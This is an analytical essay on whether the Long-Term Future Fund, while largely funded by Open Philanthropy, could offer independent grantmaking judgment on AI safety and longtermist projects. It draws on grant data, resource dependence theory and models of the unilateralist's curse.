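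But the shortage of staff partly reflected Open Philanthropy's own judgment, since it decided how many people to hire for technical AI safety. It later admitted that it had been slow to see how valuable this research was becoming. The LTFF was funding the research throughout that time, so its managers may have disagreed with Open Philanthropy about the field's importance, even if the two rarely compared opinions on particular projects.

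As chair, Bergal replaced the LTFF's three yearly application rounds, which drew about 50 applications each, with a form that anyone could submit at any time. She thought this gave the fund much of its access to projects that other funders missed because they had deadlines or supported a narrower range of work. The grants she considered "great" included ones to Manifold Markets, a prediction market site, and to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

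The open form still mostly reached people who were already close to the field. One manager looked at how some 200 of the top applicants had heard of the LTFF. Between 50 and 60 percent had done so through the effective altruism community, another 10 to 15 percent through programmes such as MATS, and fewer than 5 percent by searching online. So the LTFF probably found many people whom Open Philanthropy had no time to evaluate, but fewer who had no connection to either funder.

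The LTFF's early support for sparse autoencoders shows what small grants could achieve. These tools break down a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years to do research that came to include this method, and supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of a paper on it. Anthropic published similar work, and Zhang believed the company later hired some of the independent researchers.

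A senior figure in AI safety who read a draft of that account strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on, while the independent work did not. Even if Zhang was right about the value of the grants, there is no sign that Open Philanthropy had turned these researchers down.

### The 2024 case for the fund

During a fundraising week on the EA Forum in late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund argued that no other organisation did all of its work. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants usually ranged from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, which ruled out people who needed less. Open Philanthropy also funded little technical AI safety research compared with its other work on catastrophic risks. Other funders had application deadlines, wanted a long track record or avoided controversial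 projects.

The LTFF also claimed to have somewhat different priorities. It wanted to support researchers outside the big AI companies, who could criticise those companies more freely. It thought most large funders had real or apparent conflicts of interest, because their donors or leaders had invested in AI companies or were close to the people running them.

Good Ventures, which supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, had recently stopped funding some areas for reasons other than their expected impact. The LTFF offered to take over some of this funding. Open Philanthropy's staff might have thought highly of a project in one of these areas and still been unable to fund it, so an LTFF grant to the project would not mean the two sets of grantmakers disagreed.

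The LTFF did not say how many grants it had made in the areas Good Ventures had stopped funding. It had little money for such grants in 2025, when it gave away about $1.2 million in total. It had argued that it needed well over $1 million a year to do its job properly, since $1 million pays for only about ten people for a year.

One commenter, who donated to the LTFF by default, asked why it still made so many grants to people starting their careers. Open Philanthropy also had a programme for them, so the commenter thought the LTFF should focus on work that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund, or that the LTFF could do better, perhaps by being faster.

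If Open Philanthropy would have supported the same person anyway, a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) mostly saves Open Philanthropy money. The LTFF said it would fund fewer beginners and more people with some training, such as MATS participants. More than two-thirds of a typical MATS group applied to the LTFF.

### How far Open Philanthropy closed the gap

Within months, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical research over five months, more than the LTFF gave away in its lifetime. Researchers began with a 300-word summary and could expect a reply within two weeks. Typical grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million, though applicants could ask for quick funding for smaller expenses such as access to AI models.

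The call covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its choices were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and might not be the most important. It was especially keen on experiments, such as tests of whether AI systems could get around human oversight. It set a high bar for conceptual research on AI risk and for completely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. It would consider projects outside the 21 areas, but gave them lower priority.

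The LTFF still had an advantage for people whose ideas didn't fit the list or came after the call closed in April 2025, but that advantage shrank too. By August 2026, according to Manifund, Coefficient Giving accepted general applications and had other calls open, although it still found most of its grantees through its own research. Open Philanthropy had also accepted applications from individuals in a separate call for AI governance projects.

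| | Open Philanthropy in 2023 | Coefficient Giving by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | One full-time grantmaker for technical AI safety | About 70 people on AI safety as a whole |
| Applications for technical research | No open call | General applications, after a large call in 2025 |
| Size of grants | 10 to 20 times the LTFF's, by one manager's guess | About $1.8 million on average in 2025 |

The LTFF was often slow to respond, although its small size should also have made it faster. Its median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, and some applicants waited much longer. Coefficient Giving reported in September 2026 that it had approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. It gave this as an example of how fast it had become, so its usual pace was probably slower.

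The remaining gap was in small first grants. Coefficient Giving was still short of staff and was making larger grants than before. When EA Funds launched the LTFF's successor, it argued that many institutional funders don't make grants of around $25,000. It also thought that large funders tend to decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it, so they miss ideas that nobody thought to ask for. EA Funds had an interest in making this case because it was raising money for a fund to fill the gap, but Coefficient Giving's list of 21 areas fits this description of large funders fairly well.

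Some of the new competition for small grants came from smaller organisations. In 2026, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, started giving fast grants to individuals and new projects. It planned to give about $4 million that year, more than the LTFF gave in 2025.

### Disagreements about the same projects

In September 2023, a donor asked why Open Philanthropy wasn't funding projects that an LTFF manager had called some of the best he had ever seen. Habryka replied that he had "many disagreements" with Open Philanthropy's funding decisions, so he expected the two funders to differ. He didn't name any of these decisions, and the rest of his answer was about Open Philanthropy's lack of staff.

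Bergal also attributed the difference to Open Philanthropy's limited capacity. She added that she hadn't looked closely at the projects and didn't necessarily agree with Habryka about how good they were.

No public source seems to name a project that Open Philanthropy rejected and the LTFF funded, or the reverse. That is weak evidence of agreement, because grantmakers have good reasons to keep rejections private. Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* cites, among other reasons, confidential information about applicants and the worry that publishing criticism would discourage good people from applying.

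The managers were more open about their disagreements with one another. Some thought a research project could save the world while others considered it useless. They also disagreed about how much to trust endorsements and whether to pay graduate students far more than universities normally do. One manager gave biosecurity grants lower votes than colleagues did and thought the fund had made too many of them.

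They also disagreed about slowing AI development. One new manager strongly favoured funding work that would give safety research more time. Another was unsure whether such work would do more good than harm, partly because computing power might build up during a pause and lead to sudden progress when the pause ended.

Open Philanthropy's staff may have disagreed about the same questions, so we can't infer from these disputes how much the two funders differed. But the disputes do suggest that an applicant's chances at the LTFF depended on who read the application. Habryka said in 2023 that in the vast majority of cases one manager evaluated the grant and the chair then did a quick check. Someone else from the fund said two or three people usually evaluated a grant.

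When several managers examined an application, the LTFF favored projects that one of them strongly supported over projects that all of them mildly approved of. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people interested in AI safety, applied for money to pay a staff member and cover other costs. The main evaluator strongly supported the application, but two managers who looked closely doubted that it met the funding bar. They worried that the nonprofit was running too many projects and that its work might give newcomers a poor impression of the field. The managers voted, and the nonprofit received $99,330.

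This approach could lead the LTFF to fund projects that a more consensus-based funder would reject, but there is no public record of what Open Philanthropy thought of this project. Open Philanthropy's successor has since adopted a similarly light process, in which a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides its main evaluator.

The LTFF also said in 2024 that it tolerated more reputational risk than most funders. This might be a real difference in judgment, but the fund's tolerance probably varied between managers. Habryka had guessed a year earlier that grants with a high risk of bad publicity were among those the managers disagreed about most.

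### Projects that others had turned down

A second funder risks adverse selection, because the projects still looking for money may be the ones that better-informed funders have already rejected. Zhang described applications that sounded promising until the LTFF investigated. One academic claimed to have started a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was already common. Some applicants had produced nothing with earlier grants, and there was credible evidence that others had faked data or harmed colleagues.

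Some private donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them and the donors could pay faster. They hadn't asked the fund for its view, and when the manager checked, he or she found that the LTFF had already rejected several of the projects.

Zhang's examples mostly concern applicants the LTFF rejected, many of whom got money elsewhere. They show that the LTFF sometimes disagreed with later funders, but not how often it disagreed with Open Philanthropy. In a contrasting case, Zhang was investigating minor concerns about an applicant when he learned that another funder had already made the grant, apparently without the same checks. He later became fairly sure that none of his concerns had been justified.

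The amount of adverse selection the LTFF faced depends on how many of its applicants Open Philanthropy had already examined. Suppose 80 of 200 projects are good, and a large funder supports three-quarters of the good projects it examines and a quarter of the bad ones.

| Projects the large funder examines | Projects it leaves unfunded | Good projects among them |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 110 | 20 (18%) |
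| A random 20 | 191 | 74 (39%) |

If the large funder examines every project, less than a fifth of those left for the next funder are good. If it examines only a tenth of them, the mix barely changes. Bergal estimated a 10 percent overlap, so the LTFF had little reason to think Open Philanthropy had already taken the best projects, although other funders might have. The risk that Open Philanthropy has taken them has probably grown since it began accepting more applications.

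A commenter from Manifund doubted that avoiding bad grants should be a high priority. In the commenter's example, one project out of 100 does 1,000 units of good, four each do 100 units of harm, and the rest achieve nothing. Funding all 100 does 600 units of good overall, while careful screening might exclude the one success. If instead two projects each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm, funding everything does 1,000 units of harm overall, and screening matters much more.

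The commenter thought the first example was closer to reality and cited Manifold Markets, which had "looked pretty sketchy" when it applied for early funding. The startup programme Y Combinator and another funder turned it down, but the LTFF backed it, and the grant later became one of Bergal's favourites. Open Philanthropy isn't known to have rejected the project.

### The shared funding bar

Zhang said that in about 2021 and 2022 the LTFF was, to some degree, trying to use a funding bar shared by all longtermist funders. In practice this meant keeping its bar close to Open Philanthropy's.

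A funder can use the same funding bar as another and still disagree with it about which projects are best. Suppose the LTFF's managers score four projects 9, 7, 5 and 3. With a bar of 6, they fund the top two. If Open Philanthropy raises its bar and they raise theirs to 8 in response, they fund only the top one, even though their opinion of the project that scored 7 hasn't changed.

Coordinating in this way makes sense because similar bars keep either funder from spending money on weak projects while the other turns down strong ones. If the LTFF is rejecting projects much better than the ones Open Philanthropy is funding, the field would benefit from moving money to the LTFF.

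But this only works if the managers can tell how good Open Philanthropy's weakest grants are. They also need some idea of what Open Philanthropy could achieve by saving its money for later, and Zhang said he was very confused about this because its reserves were so large. By copying its bar, the managers were partly relying on a judgment about future opportunities that they couldn't check.

The LTFF's funding bar diverged from Open Philanthropy's in 2023 because the LTFF was short of money. Zhang expected the LTFF's weakest grants that summer to be noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's, and thought a typical longtermist grantmaker at Open Philanthropy would probably agree. If so, the two funders had similar opinions about which projects were good, but the LTFF couldn't afford as many of them.

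Comparing grants from the previous two years, Zhang guessed that LTFF managers would prefer their own and Open Philanthropy's staff would prefer theirs. This suggests some disagreement about which projects were best, although most grantmakers probably think well of their own choices.

Zhang expected the LTFF's funding bar to return to a level similar to Open Philanthropy's by about October 2023, two months after the separation began. By spring 2024, the bar had fallen to roughly its early 2023 level. Zhang and colleagues expected it to vary more with individual donations than it had through 2022. The separation therefore gave other donors more influence over how selective the LTFF was, even if its managers did not change their minds about any project.

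### Trust in Open Philanthropy's evaluations

Zhang said Open Philanthropy's opinion of a project did not much affect his own evaluation, with a few exceptions. If Open Philanthropy had already funded a project, he spent less time checking whether it might cause reputational damage, because he thought Open Philanthropy was good at spotting that risk. In technical fields where Open Philanthropy had experience, such as biosecurity, he might ask why it had funded or rejected an applicant.

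Asking for an explanation doesn't necessarily mean deferring. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers often knew important facts that Zhang didn't, and a manager who learns that an applicant has misled another funder should take that into account. Skipping a check is different, because the LTFF will then probably miss any problem that Open Philanthropy missed.

Before the match, the LTFF's managers did less work evaluating organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported, so a decision not to fund one is weak evidence of what they thought of it. Zhang planned to reduce Open Philanthropy's influence on his own thinking in future.

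EA Funds had disclosed that some managers wanted to defer to Open Philanthropy more than the Open Philanthropy grantmaker evaluating EA Funds thought necessary, so direct pressure from that grantmaker probably doesn't explain it. The managers may have respected Open Philanthropy's greater experience or worried about losing its money. Parikh didn't say whether any decision changed as a result.

Open Philanthropy's views could also reach the LTFF through Bergal's checks on applications, but she took lessons from the LTFF back to Open Philanthropy too. If the two funders became more alike while she worked for both, some or all of the change may have been at Open Philanthropy.

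### Grants before and after the separation

The LTFF's grants remained about the same size after August 2023, until at least March 2024. If Open Philanthropy had been holding the fund back before then, we might expect them to have changed.

| Period | Grants | Average grant | Applications approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | about $38,000 | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 263 | about $35,000 | 30% |
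| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | about $38,000 | 19% |
| 2025 | 20 | about $60,000 | not published |

The share of applications the LTFF approved fell by about a third, mostly because it had less money and raised its bar for funding. The larger average grant in 2025 comes from only 20 grants, so a few big ones could explain it. The period from May 2023 to March 2024 is also an imperfect test, since it began three months before the separation and Bergal was still chair for about half of it.

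The LTFF did change which fields it funded. By September 2023, the managers had decided to spend nearly all their limited money on AI alignment, and nobody on the team objected. They later raised their bar for funding mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because they thought other funders and employers were now supporting it well. They made these decisions because of a shortage of money or what others were funding, so neither is good evidence that they felt freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

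The interpretability decision may still reflect a difference in priorities. A third of the areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call were about making AI models easier to understand, about a year after the LTFF had become stricter about this kind of work. But both funders were trying to avoid paying for more of what was already common. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders, which had become the most popular approach.

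Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the organisations and people that both funders supported before and after the separation. Such a comparison would be hard to do well with the public databases. Of the LTFF's 141 grantees between May 2023 and March 2024, 38 (about 27 percent) asked for an anonymous public report or none at all, so they would be difficult to match by name. Open Philanthropy may also count a whole fellowship programme as one grant, while the LTFF would list each person separately.

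A list of shared recipients would also omit applications that one funder approved and the other rejected. A proper test would need both funders' private records on everyone who applied to both, with the reasons for each decision. Even those records might not settle the question. If the 10 percent overlap applied to approved grants, there would be about 26 cases from the year to March 2023 and 14 from the following period, enough to detect only a large change in how often the two funders disagreed.

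## Can a fund that depends on the dominant funder offer real diversity of judgment?

A fund that depends on the dominant funder can keep its own judgment, but not very securely. Open Philanthropy's money gave the LTFF's managers a reason to agree with Open Philanthropy, though they could have agreed just as closely if all their money had come from other donors. The two funders also saw mostly different applicants, so even with completely independent judgment, each would have funded few good projects that the other had rejected.

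### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean that a fund's money comes from elsewhere, that its staff work for nobody else, that it has its own procedure for choosing grants, or that its managers reach their own conclusions. Only the last of these, independence of judgment, bears directly on diversity. A fund has it to the degree that its decisions would stay the same if its main funder held different views. The 2023 separation dealt mostly with money and staff, probably because anyone can check those, whereas nobody can observe independence of judgment.

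The LTFF has had different kinds of independence from Open Philanthropy at different times. It seems to have started out financially independent, since no known Open Philanthropy grant to the fund predates late 2021, but Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy chose its first grants. By early 2024, the fund no longer had a chair from Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy had just supplied two-thirds of the money raised through the match.

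In 2021 and 2022, the fund's managers had their own application form and took their own votes. But they also tried to keep their funding bar close to Open Philanthropy's, so their decisions partly followed its standard.

Having other donors doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. Zhang thought in 2023 that several medium-sized grantmakers, including Longview and Effective Giving, were more or less openly treating their grants as substitutes for Open Philanthropy's least valuable ones, with a few extra constraints. If so, their donors were funding separate organisations that took their standard from Open Philanthropy. But Zhang was describing the LTFF's competitors, and used the point to argue that the LTFF's grants were better.

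Oliver Habryka told donors that he disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's decisions while it was providing much of the LTFF's funding. Managers can also hold independent opinions without acting on them. Caleb Parikh narrowed the range of grants he would consider to suit CEA, the fund's host, without changing his mind about which projects were good.

Finally, independence doesn't guarantee disagreement. Two managers who have never met may both reject a proposal because it is bad.

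### The argument from dependence

The case against the LTFF as a source of diversity goes like this:

1. The main funder can withdraw its money.
2. The fund's managers therefore anticipate the funder's wishes.
3. The fund's decisions therefore converge on the ones the funder would have made.

The best-known academic version of this worry is resource dependence theory. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argued that organisations are not autonomous because they rely on a network of other organisations for what they need to survive. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Davis and Cobb (2009) trace the theory's account of power to an earlier article by Emerson. On this account, A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and can't get elsewhere, and each can have power over the other at the same time.

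By this measure, the LTFF depended on Open Philanthropy most for its operating costs, which no other donor was paying. Open Philanthropy also depended a little on the LTFF to evaluate small technical grants, since it had almost nobody to handle them. But Open Philanthropy could have managed without those grants much more easily than the LTFF could have managed without an operations budget.

The theory lists ways for an organisation to manage dependence. It can find other suppliers, form an alliance, give the supplier's representative a seat on its board, or merge with the supplier, which is the most constraining option. Davis and Cobb describe the board seat as "trading sovereignty for support", because the representative gains an interest in the organisation's survival.

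Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, its main funder. That looks like an extreme version of that trade, but her position at Open Philanthropy seems to have brought the LTFF little extra support.

The theory is more useful for finding where pressure might come from than for measuring it. Davis and Cobb note that much of the early evidence compared whole industries, and a pattern among groups need not hold for their members. They cite an old finding that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less literate on average than native-born people. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry and colleagues (2013) attribute to Pfeffer the worry that the theory had become little more than an "appealing metaphor".

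### The threat of withdrawal

Open Philanthropy could withdraw its money, and by spring 2025 it had stopped paying for the funds' grants. The threat of withdrawal was probably most serious in mid-2023, when the LTFF had little in reserve.

EA Funds said that Open Philanthropy's grants had come with minimal restrictions. This is a good reply to the charge that Open Philanthropy controlled how the managers spent its money, but a weaker reply to the argument about dependence, because even a funder that attaches no conditions to a grant still decides whether to make another.

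*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a very different field, an unconditional $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had described soft drinks as a significant factor in tooth decay, but later called the scientific evidence unclear. We can't tell from a single case whether the gift caused the change, but if it did, no formal condition was needed.

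### Anticipating the funder's wishes

EA Funds said that Open Philanthropy as an organisation had limited visibility into the funds' activities, and a funder can't punish a grant it doesn't know about. But the LTFF published reports on most of its grants, and its chair could see nearly everything, so limited visibility protected the other managers' private discussions better than it protected the fund's decisions.

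The managers had to know what a donor wanted before they could cater to it. Zhang considered it an advantage that the LTFF mostly didn't know its donors' preferences, and in some cases didn't know who the donors were. Open Philanthropy was the obvious exception, because it published its grants and one of its employees chaired the LTFF. Small donors had little power over the managers anyway, and not knowing donors' preferences did little to protect the managers from the influence of Open Philanthropy, which had the most power over them.

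A manager who knows what a funder wants may still not provide it. Ozan Jaquette's lecture notes on Pfeffer and Salancik's book list three ways to handle outside demands: comply with them, avoid them or find other sources of money. The deference to Open Philanthropy that some LTFF managers favoured may not have been compliance. If they thought its staff knew more than they did, they would have deferred even if it had never funded the LTFF.

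The evidence on how donations relate to behaviour is better for American nonprofits. Bertrand and colleagues matched gifts from large companies' foundations with the comments that companies and nonprofits submitted on proposed federal regulations between 2003 and 2016. In the year after a company's gift, the recipient was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same regulation as the company. Their comments were also more alike than other comments on that regulation, especially soon after a gift.

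These comparisons account for some companies and nonprofits generally caring about the same issues, but they don't prove that the money changed anyone's opinion. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that nonprofits may change what they write in exchange for support, or that companies may pick out nonprofits that already agree with them on a current issue and help them speak up.

Selection seems at least as plausible as influence in explaining any similarity between the LTFF's judgment and Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy supported the fund partly because it had often liked the fund's choices, and it hired both fund chairs, presumably because it respected their judgment. Both could have happened without any manager changing a vote.

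Selection can still mislead other people. Bertrand and colleagues argue that regulators who don't know about a corporate gift may treat the recipient's comment as independent confirmation of the company's view. An outside donor who sees Open Philanthropy and the LTFF both supporting a project could make the same mistake. The risk was smaller for the LTFF because EA Funds and Open Philanthropy disclosed their relationship, whereas the corporate gifts were hard to trace.

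Studies of other grantees suggest that the pressure is often indirect. Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Philanthropy Affects the Shape of Nonprofit Journalism* reports that Scott and co-authors found foundations did not directly restrict journalists' autonomy, at least in the narrow sense of controlling how newsrooms used their resources. *Negotiating for Survival*, which examines four medium-sized British charities, warns that funders' reporting requirements may shift a charity's attention from its mission to the funder's needs. The LTFF was probably less exposed to this pressure than most charities because its grants came with so few restrictions.

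### Why decisions might not converge

A manager who tries to please a funder won't necessarily copy its decisions if the funder wants disagreement. Claire Zabel said Open Philanthropy supported other grantmakers partly to guard against its possible blind spots, so the fund's managers had some reason to think that choosing grants much like Open Philanthropy's would disappoint it.

People can't easily recognise their own blind spots. Suppose Open Philanthropy underrates a kind of research and the LTFF makes ten grants for it. To an Open Philanthropy grantmaker reviewing the fund, those grants look like mistakes. The grantmaker may conclude that the LTFF has poor judgment, even though a second funder is supposed to make exactly these grants.

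A funder can avoid rewarding agreement by judging how carefully a fund reasons, or by waiting to see what its grants achieve. Zabel's praise for the two funds' processes is consistent with wanting them to disagree with Open Philanthropy. But she also valued them for finding projects that Open Philanthropy liked, and that standard favors a fund that shares its taste and looks in different places.

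Waiting for results is fairer, but it can take years. A fund that was right about technical safety research in 2022, before Open Philanthropy agreed, still needed money in 2023.

Depending on Open Philanthropy's money makes the fund's judgments more likely to converge with Open Philanthropy's, but convergence isn't inevitable, and much depends on how Open Philanthropy evaluates the fund. Convergence is sometimes a good sign. If both funders change their minds because of the same new evidence, the field makes better decisions despite losing some variety.

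### How much a second judgment is worth

Suppose two funders each reject 40 percent of good projects. If their errors are independent, 16 percent of good projects get funding from neither, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they always make the same errors, that share is 40 percent, because the second funder rejects every good project the first one rejected.

Real funders are probably in between. If two funders each make errors at rate *p* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, both are wrong in a share *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) of cases. With an error rate of 40 percent and a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28 percent.

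When funders disagree, a harmful project also gets a second chance at funding. Suppose each funder approves 10 percent of harmful projects, and the correlations are the same.

| Correlation between errors | Good projects that both reject | Good projects that at least one approves | Harmful projects that at least one approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 10% |

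Complete independence therefore gets 24 more of every 100 good projects funded than complete agreement does, but also 9 more of every 100 harmful ones. If good and harmful projects are equally common, independence is worth having unless a harmful project does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a good project does good. If there is one harmful project for every ten good ones, that threshold is about 27.

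The table assumes that both funders examine every project, but Bergal estimated that only about a tenth of the LTFF's stronger applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. Suppose the LTFF examines 100 good projects and Open Philanthropy examines only 10 of them. Open Philanthropy alone funds 6. If the LTFF judges projects exactly as Open Philanthropy does, the total rises to 60. If the LTFF's errors are completely independent of Open Philanthropy's, the total is about 62.

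With so little overlap, nearly all of the LTFF's contribution comes from reading applications, and almost none from disagreeing with Open Philanthropy. Disagreement would contribute more if the larger funder examined more projects. If it looked at half of them, independence between the two funders' errors would save 12 good projects instead of 2. Diversity of judgment has therefore probably become more valuable since Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, began accepting general applications.

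The projects that Open Philanthropy examined depended on how it had staffed each field, but the calculation treats them as a random sample. A second funder that disagrees about which fields matter can do far more than one that disagrees only about individual proposals.

### The unilateralist's curse

The drawback in the last column of the table is an example of a more general problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several well-meaning people who can each take the same action alone. Each person estimates the action's value imperfectly and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore goes ahead if just one person is too optimistic, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

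In their model, each person's estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error. If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful action, the probability that at least one of *N* people approves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For an action with a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single funder approves it about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one funder approves it rises to 29 percent with two funders and about 50 percent with four.

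The problem in the model comes from letting the highest estimate decide, and it arises even though nobody is selfish or biased towards action. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the person who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much.

A small grant fits the model quite well, because one funder is often enough for a project to start. Zhang raised the same concern about new grantmakers. When others have passed on a project, a newcomer can't easily tell whether they never looked at it or rejected it for good reasons, bad reasons, or reasons that don't matter to the newcomer. A newcomer who funds everything that looks good will make too many of the mistakes the others avoided.

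How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistaken grant could do. Zhang said that funders mostly reject projects because the expected results don't justify the expense. If the LTFF wrongly gives $40,000 to an unproductive researcher, it mainly loses the money. The curse is a much stronger objection to funding work that could do serious damage, such as research that might help someone build a biological weapon.

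Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing information and reasoning before deciding. Each person can also allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic in the group by acting only when their estimate is well above zero. When true values and errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. For a grantmaker, this means demanding more from a project if a competent funder could have backed it and chose not to.

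Funders can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for example by majority vote. With only two funders, this is drastic because both must approve every grant. In the earlier example with independent errors, this rule would cut harmful grants to 1 percent but would fund only 36 percent of good projects, fewer than either funder would support alone.

The opposite problem arises when any one participant can block an action. The most pessimistic participant then decides the outcome, and too many good projects are rejected. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. A charity that hosts a fund and can refuse its grants has a similar power, although it usually refuses for legal reasons unrelated to a project's merits.

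They also doubt that conformity would have served people well in the past, since many advances came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have had too much deference for other reasons.

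*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes their concession about history as a reason to favour unilateral action. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects more narrowly that people wrongly think the curse affects everyone who can act alone. That seems right, since someone who knows about the problem can raise their threshold for acting without anyone's permission. A second funder can do the same and still often disagree with the first.

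### Would other donors bring different judgment?

If other donors had replaced all of Open Philanthropy's money in 2022, and the managers and applicants had stayed the same, the LTFF would have made nearly the same grants, except where its managers had been deferring to Open Philanthropy because of its money. Apart from any such deference, donors influenced how many projects the LTFF could fund and whether these managers could keep making grants, but not which projects they chose.

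Many of the donors also belonged to the same effective altruism community as the managers and applicants. Donors who have read the same arguments as Open Philanthropy's staff will probably share some of its blind spots.

Changing the applicants might do more for diversity than changing the donors. In Zhang's discussion, someone answering for the LTFF wanted more applications from outside western Europe and the English-speaking countries, partly for intellectual diversity, and said the fund had received few relevant ones from developing countries. In another answer, the hope was that researchers could enter AI alignment without joining the effective altruism or rationalist communities, which put some academics off.

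Having many donors makes it harder for any one of them to threaten the fund, but finding them takes time. *The crowding‐out effect within government funding*, a study of American international-development nonprofits from 1995 to 2014, found that nonprofits with more money from one major government funder received significantly less from other government funders. The pattern was weaker among large organisations, which can manage more relationships with funders than a small fund like the LTFF, whose managers mostly worked part-time.

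Concentrated funding doesn't necessarily limit an organisation's growth. *Benefits and Drivers of Nonprofit Revenue Concentration* found that among more than 200 Swiss charities, those with more concentrated revenue grew more between 2005 and 2012. Bridgespan (2025) found that most small and midsize American nonprofits relied on one main category of funding. But a category such as individual donations can include thousands of people who never coordinate, so none of them has the power of a single large donor. Neither study measured whether organisations kept their independent judgment.

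New donors can also bring their own pressures. Zhang was wary of money from AI companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. He feared that the LTFF might accept it because safety seemed a better use for the money than building more powerful AI, then regret the association a few years later. The LTFF had no plans to raise money from companies in 2023. This concern is more pressing now that the field expects large donations from those companies' employees, since people whose wealth depends on a company's shares may be reluctant to fund its critics.

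*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* argues that money from donors who avoid unusual projects or impose arbitrary constraints is worth less per dollar than flexible money. By that standard, Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF were valuable, and the LTFF could become less free if it replaced them with restricted gifts.

Fundraising can affect what managers say. One answer in Zhang's discussion said a new chair would have to avoid subtle failures of integrity, such as overlooking the fund's mistakes when talking to funders. Not knowing what donors preferred had protected the managers from some of this, but Zhang thought it also wasted a lot of potential. Until shortly before the discussion, the LTFF hadn't offered to talk to its largest donors. Getting to know them might bring in more money, and the managers would also learn what those donors liked to hear.

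### Comparing the safeguards

A fund that wants to take a dominant funder's money and keep its own judgment has several options.

| Safeguard | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year unrestricted grant | Managers can disagree for a few years without losing money | The pressure returns before renewal |
| Limit on one donor's share | The fund can survive a withdrawal | Other donors may think alike |
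| Matching | Outsiders help decide how much the funder gives | The funder can still end the match |
| Separate staff | The funder's opinions and knowledge of decisions travel less easily | Managers may defer anyway |
| Funders choose among evaluators | Evaluators can back projects without agreeing with one another | Evaluators may court the largest funders |

A multi-year grant only helps if it is large enough to last. Open Philanthropy's award of February 2022 covered two years, but EA Funds received three more awards before that period ended, so Open Philanthropy's opinion of the managers mattered for nearly all of that time. Securing three years of operating costs would have been cheaper, at about $2.1 million, which is less than any of the three shared awards of 2023. It would also have protected the part of the budget that had only one donor.

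Limiting a donor's share is simple but can make a fund very small. Parikh expected ordinary donors to give $120,000 a month in 2023. A limit of one-half would have let Open Philanthropy add another $120,000 a month, and a limit of one-third only $60,000. Even with the one-half limit, ordinary donors would have had to give more than four times what Parikh expected for the fund to reach the $1 million a month its managers wanted.

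A two-for-one match works like a flexible cap of two-thirds on Open Philanthropy's share of the funding. The managers depended less on Open Philanthropy's opinion while the match lasted, but Open Philanthropy had set the rate, the time limit and the conditions.

Separate staff are the easiest safeguard for outsiders to verify. They probably help most when an employee of the funder would otherwise see every decision, as Bergal did. But grantmakers at the two organisations can still learn a lot from each other. A sensible compromise is for managers to score a project before asking what the other funder thinks. This lets them form their own view first and still hear about any past misconduct by the applicant.

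EA Funds described a method for Lightcone Commons that addresses diversity of judgment more directly by letting funders choose among evaluators. A project that one evaluator supports and the others dislike will still receive money if at least one funder trusts that evaluator enough.

This works only if the evaluators think differently from one another and some funders are willing to follow the unusual ones. An evaluator whom nobody picks has no influence, so evaluators who want to take part again have a reason to learn what Jaan Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz likes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its evaluators regularly, mainly so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. This might also make evaluators less inclined to please the funders, since doing well in one round wouldn't guarantee them a place in the next.
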